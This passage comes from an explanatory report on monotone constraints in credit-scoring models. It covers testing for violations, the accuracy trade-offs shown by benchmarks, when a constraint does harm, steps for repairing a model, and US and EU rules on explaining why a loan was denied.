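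A common way to enforce a monotone constraint in a neural network is to forbid negative weights on every path from the constrained feature to the score. This would remove the dip in the first section's savings curve, which came from a weight of −0.079. But it would also prevent the network from learning that each extra thousand helps a little less than the one before, because with positive weights its units can only make the curve steeper. Designers therefore also use units that level off.

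A looser method adds a penalty whenever the score slopes the wrong way at a sampled input. This keeps the network more flexible but doesn't guarantee that the score is monotone between the samples.

### Testing a finished model

A lender may have bought its model, or trained it without constraints, and still want to know whether it is monotone. A violation consists of two inputs that differ in one feature, where the one that should score higher scores lower. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, give an example from an invented loan model:

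| | Income (thousands) | Children | Contract duration | Predicted loan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First applicant | 30 | 0 | 9 | High |
| Second applicant | 30 | 0 | 10 | Medium |

The second applicant has a longer contract and gets a smaller loan. Anyone with access to the model can confirm this by running it on both applicants. The five training cases contain no such contradiction, but none of them combines a contract shorter than 10 with an income of 30 or more, so training on them could not correct the model there.

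Finding such a pair is the hard part. Sharma and Wehrheim train a simple decision tree to imitate the model and translate the tree into logical formulas. They then use a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of formulas, to find two inputs on which the tree violates monotonicity. If the model also violates it on this pair, the search ends. Otherwise they add both inputs to the tree's training data, retrain the tree and try again.

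They tested 90 models, built with nine learning methods on ten datasets, none of which were about loans. The search found violations in 68 models. Random testing with spread-out test cases found them in 58, and a standard random testing tool found them in 42. Two of the 68 were LightGBM models trained with monotone constraints, and both random methods missed them. LightGBM's code has changed since 2020, but a lender should still test a model that is supposed to be monotone by construction.

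Eight of the ten logistic regressions also failed. With two classes, as in the census data, a logistic regression can fail this test only if some feature's weight has the wrong sign. The test checks whether the prediction ever falls when it should rise, so it detects effects in the wrong direction as well as dips.

A search that finds no violations does not prove that the model is monotone. In nine of the 90 models, random testing found violations that the solver-based search missed. By the sampling rule from the section on hospital test patients, finding no violation in 299 random pairs gives 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% of such pairs violate the condition. Sharma and Wehrheim compared predicted classes. A lender should compare scores instead, because comparing classes misses dips that do not cross the decision threshold.

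Proof requires an exact search on the model itself. For a feature that should raise the score, the solver looks for

max over x and c ≥ 0 of f(x) − f(x with the feature raised by c)

If the maximum is zero, the model is monotone in that feature. If it is positive, the solver returns the worst pair and the size of the fall. For the savings curve, the largest fall is 0.14, between 5 and 9 thousand. The integer programs used for exact counterfactual search can find this maximum for tree ensembles and for networks with simple units, although solving time can grow very quickly with model size. For an additive model without pairwise terms, the lender can read the answer off the curves without a solver.

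### What constraints cost in accuracy

The benchmark by Koklev is the most useful recent evidence on credit data. It covers three libraries for boosted trees and gives the constrained and unconstrained models the same data splits and the same range of settings. In a second experiment, Koklev reversed the constraints on purpose, for example by forcing higher income to increase the predicted risk. The table shows the loss in AUC relative to the unconstrained model:

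| Dataset | Test cases | Constrained features | Loss with expected directions | Loss with reversed directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German loans | 300 | 4 of 20 | −0.5% to 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 9,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 5.6% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 3,151 | 41 of 64 | 2.0% to 2.9% | about 4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1% to 0.2% | 21.2% |
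| LendingClub | 225,277 | 3 of 8 | 0.0% to 0.1% | 9.7% |

A large consumer lender that constrains a few features loses almost no predictive performance. The German results are too uncertain to show whether the constraints help or hurt, because the test set has only 300 cases. For Taiwan, Koklev plots predicted risk against repayment delay and finds dips in the unconstrained model that the constraint removes.

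The Polish figures understate the problem, because the constrained models scored 14% to 16% lower on a measure that focuses on how well a model identifies the few companies that fail. Koklev suggests that so many constraints may leave the models too little flexibility for a dataset of this size.

Reversing the constraints also helps check whether the expected directions are right. On Give Me Some Credit, the expected directions caused almost no performance loss and the reversed ones caused a 21% loss, so the data strongly support the expected ones. On the Polish data the two losses are much closer, which suggests that some of the 41 expectations may be wrong. A lender could find out which by constraining one feature at a time.

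### When a constraint is the wrong repair

A monotone constraint can hide a real pattern when the true relationship both rises and falls. Koklev advises against constraining age without good evidence, because its effect on default is often U-shaped. An example in XGBoost's documentation shows the problem, perhaps unintentionally. The simulated outcome depends on a feature x through 5x + sin(10πx), which rises by 5 as x goes from 0 to 1 but falls by about 1.5 between x = 0.055 and x = 0.145. The constrained model smooths out this real fall.

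Experts may also disagree about which effects should be monotone. On the census records, Sharma and Wehrheim assume that capital gains should only raise predicted income, while Auguste and colleagues leave that effect unconstrained. Both expect income to rise with age, but in Apley's plots of the same data, the predicted chance of a high income declines after about 50.

A constraint can also hurt people the unconstrained model treated correctly. The best non-decreasing fit to the savings curve lowers the score at 5 thousand from 0.62 to 0.55 and keeps it there until 9 thousand. With a threshold of 0.60, the bank now approves everyone with at least 10.25 thousand. Applicants who save more than they were advised to are still approved, but the applicant with 4 thousand has to save another 6.25 thousand instead of 0.55 thousand. If the dip came from people living on redundancy pay, salaried applicants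 with 5 thousand now lose their loans because of that dip. The constraint has spread the error over more people, and the bank still does not record who has lost a job.

A monotone constraint can hide a fault in the data while making its effect on the model worse. In the earlier example of late-payment codes, the linear model fitted the coded records by giving one kind of late payment a negative weight, which produced the advice to pay late. If the bank forbids negative weights, the model can fit these records only by shrinking all three weights almost to zero. The advice to pay late disappears, but the model now nearly ignores late payments, with each one raising the odds of default by about 1% instead of 65%. Boosted trees would be less affected, because they can separate the coded records with a cut-off.

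Constraining one feature can shift the penalty to a correlated one. Suppose the bank also records each applicant's largest recent deposit. Redundancy pay can raise both savings and this figure, so if higher savings can no longer lower the score, training may penalise large deposits instead. An applicant who deposits her annual bonus then loses points, and testing savings alone does not reveal the problem.

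Finally, constraining each feature separately does not ensure that their effects are ranked correctly. In Chen and Ye's example from the first section, the predicted risk rose with each kind of late payment, as it should, yet a borrower could lower it by letting a newer debt become seriously overdue. Preventing this requires a further constraint that a seriously late payment must count at least as much as a slightly late one.

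### Keep, constrain, edit or retrain

Since the right repair depends on the cause, a lender that finds a violation should look for the cause before it adds a constraint. A reasonable order is:

1. **Measure the effect.** Find the pair of inputs with the largest fall in score, and count the real applicants in that range and those whose decision depends on it.
2. **Check the records.** Look for codes, filled-in values and ranges with few cases, and compare the curve with the actual default rates. If there is a fault, correct it and retrain without a constraint. If the effect disappears, it needs no further repair.
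3. **Retrain on fresh samples.** An effect that comes and goes is probably chance. Constrain the feature, since this costs little and keeps the effect from returning the next time the bank updates the model.
4. **Ask what would happen to one person.** If the effect persists in clean data, it may hold for an applicant who changes only this feature. A loan that is too small to be profitable is an example. Keep such an effect and tell applicants about it. If the effect comes from something the bank does not record, such as job loss, record it and retrain. If that is impossible, a constraint may be the best compromise, but the bank should check who loses a loan because of it.
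5. **Edit only with outside knowledge.** Editing makes sense when experts know the right shape and the data cannot show it, as with asthma in the pneumonia model.
6. **Test every feature again.** The effect may have moved.

Additive models are the easiest to edit, but lenders can also edit trees after training. *Prediction Rule Reshaping* (2018) describes a method for random forests that follows a person through a tree as one feature rises, notes each final group she would land in, and changes the groups' values so that they never fall along the way. Isotonic classification trees, covered in the survey *Monotonic classification* (2018), make a similar adjustment, using the new values that add the least error on the training data. Both methods keep the original splits, some of which the software may have chosen to fit the dip, whereas training with a constraint lets it choose better ones.

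For step 4, the lender can train three versions of the model: one with the feature unconstrained, one with it constrained in the expected direction, and one with it constrained in the opposite direction. If all three are about equally accurate, the feature hardly matters and the lender can drop it. If the third version is the most accurate, the lender should re-examine the expected direction.

### Reasons for denial in the United States

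The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require a lender that denies credit to give the specific, principal reasons. The lender must name the factors the model actually used, even if the applicant cannot see what they have to do with repayment. But under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without saying whether she had lived at her address for too short a time.

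This omits the information that would reveal a wrong direction. One accepted way to choose the reasons is to compare the applicant's points for each feature with the average among applicants who just passed. The applicant with 7 thousand in savings loses points because she is in the dip, so her notice might list "savings". The applicant with 4 thousand might get the same notice, although she needs more savings and the first applicant could get the loan with less. Both notices are accurate, but both applicants will conclude that they have too little in savings.

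The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued two circulars on how the duty applies to complex models. In the first, from 2022, it rejected the excuse that a model was "too complicated or opaque to understand", as ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported. In the second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it told lenders not to pick reasons from its sample checklist if these did not accurately describe the decision. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The agency might later reissue some of the withdrawn documents, according to WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*.

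The duty still applies after the withdrawal because it comes from the Act and the regulation, but the agency's clearest statements that it applies in full to machine learning are gone. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, writes that the CFPB issued a new "Circular 2026-03" on 5 May 2026. Its number and content closely resemble those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so this may be a mix-up, and lenders should check with the agency before relying on it.

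The CFPB issued amendments to Regulation B on 22 April 2026, and they took effect on 21 July, according to NASCUS's *CFPB Rule Summaries*. Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) lists changes to special purpose credit programmes and to liability for disparate impact, which is harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral. It lists no change to the notice requirement.

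Two lawsuits challenge the amendments. The plaintiffs in National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) include BLDS and SolasAI, two firms that test lending models for bias. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

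Checks for disparate impact give lenders a reason to probe their models, but lenders will have less reason to run these checks if the amendments survive in court. In one such check, Fang and colleagues calculate the smallest change that would get each rejected mortgage applicant approved. They found that women needed larger changes than men even when the model met standard fairness criteria. Their method cut this gap by more than half with a modest effect on predictions. A lender that ran such a check on a more flexible model would produce thousands of counterfactuals and would easily notice any that involved saving less.

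Bank examiners are better placed than applicants to find a dip, because they can ask a bank for its tests and curves. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. The Federal Reserve has also warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. A model can pass a check for proxies but fail a monotonicity test, or vice versa.

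### Explanation rights in the European Union

European law comes closer to requiring a counterfactual. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a person can ask for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision that significantly affects them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment rated the customer a poor risk.

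The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, in a form an ordinary person can understand. Neither a mathematical formula nor a list of every step in the calculation is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

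The suggestion supports counterfactual explanations but does not make them compulsory, and it leaves open which change the lender should describe. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant with 7 thousand in savings either that she would have got the loan with less, which exposes the dip, or that she would have got it with more, which does not. The court did not require lenders to say whether their advice still holds if an applicant goes beyond the suggested change, information that the explanation cards from the previous section would include.

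Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk AI systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals. The person affected can ask the lender for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. A list of the most important features might satisfy this without showing whether each one raised or lowered the score. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, so the data protection rules will often remain the main route to an explanation.

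EU legislators have postponed the obligations for high-risk systems such as those used in credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They did not mention Article 86, but they also postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so applicants probably cannot rely on the article before December 2027. From then on, developers will have to examine their training data for gaps and bias and document how they tested the model. This work could uncover faults such as the late-payment codes, but the Act does not specifically require a test for monotone effects.

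In the meantime, a consumer organisation could use the right to an explanation recognised in the Austrian case to look for dips in a lender's scores without access to the model. It could ask many of the lender's rejected applicants to request explanations, then compare the answers. If two similar people got opposite advice about savings, the organisation would have good reason to ask a data protection authority to examine the model. This method depends on the lender telling each applicant the nearest change that would have reversed the decision. An authority that can run the model could plot the curve directly.
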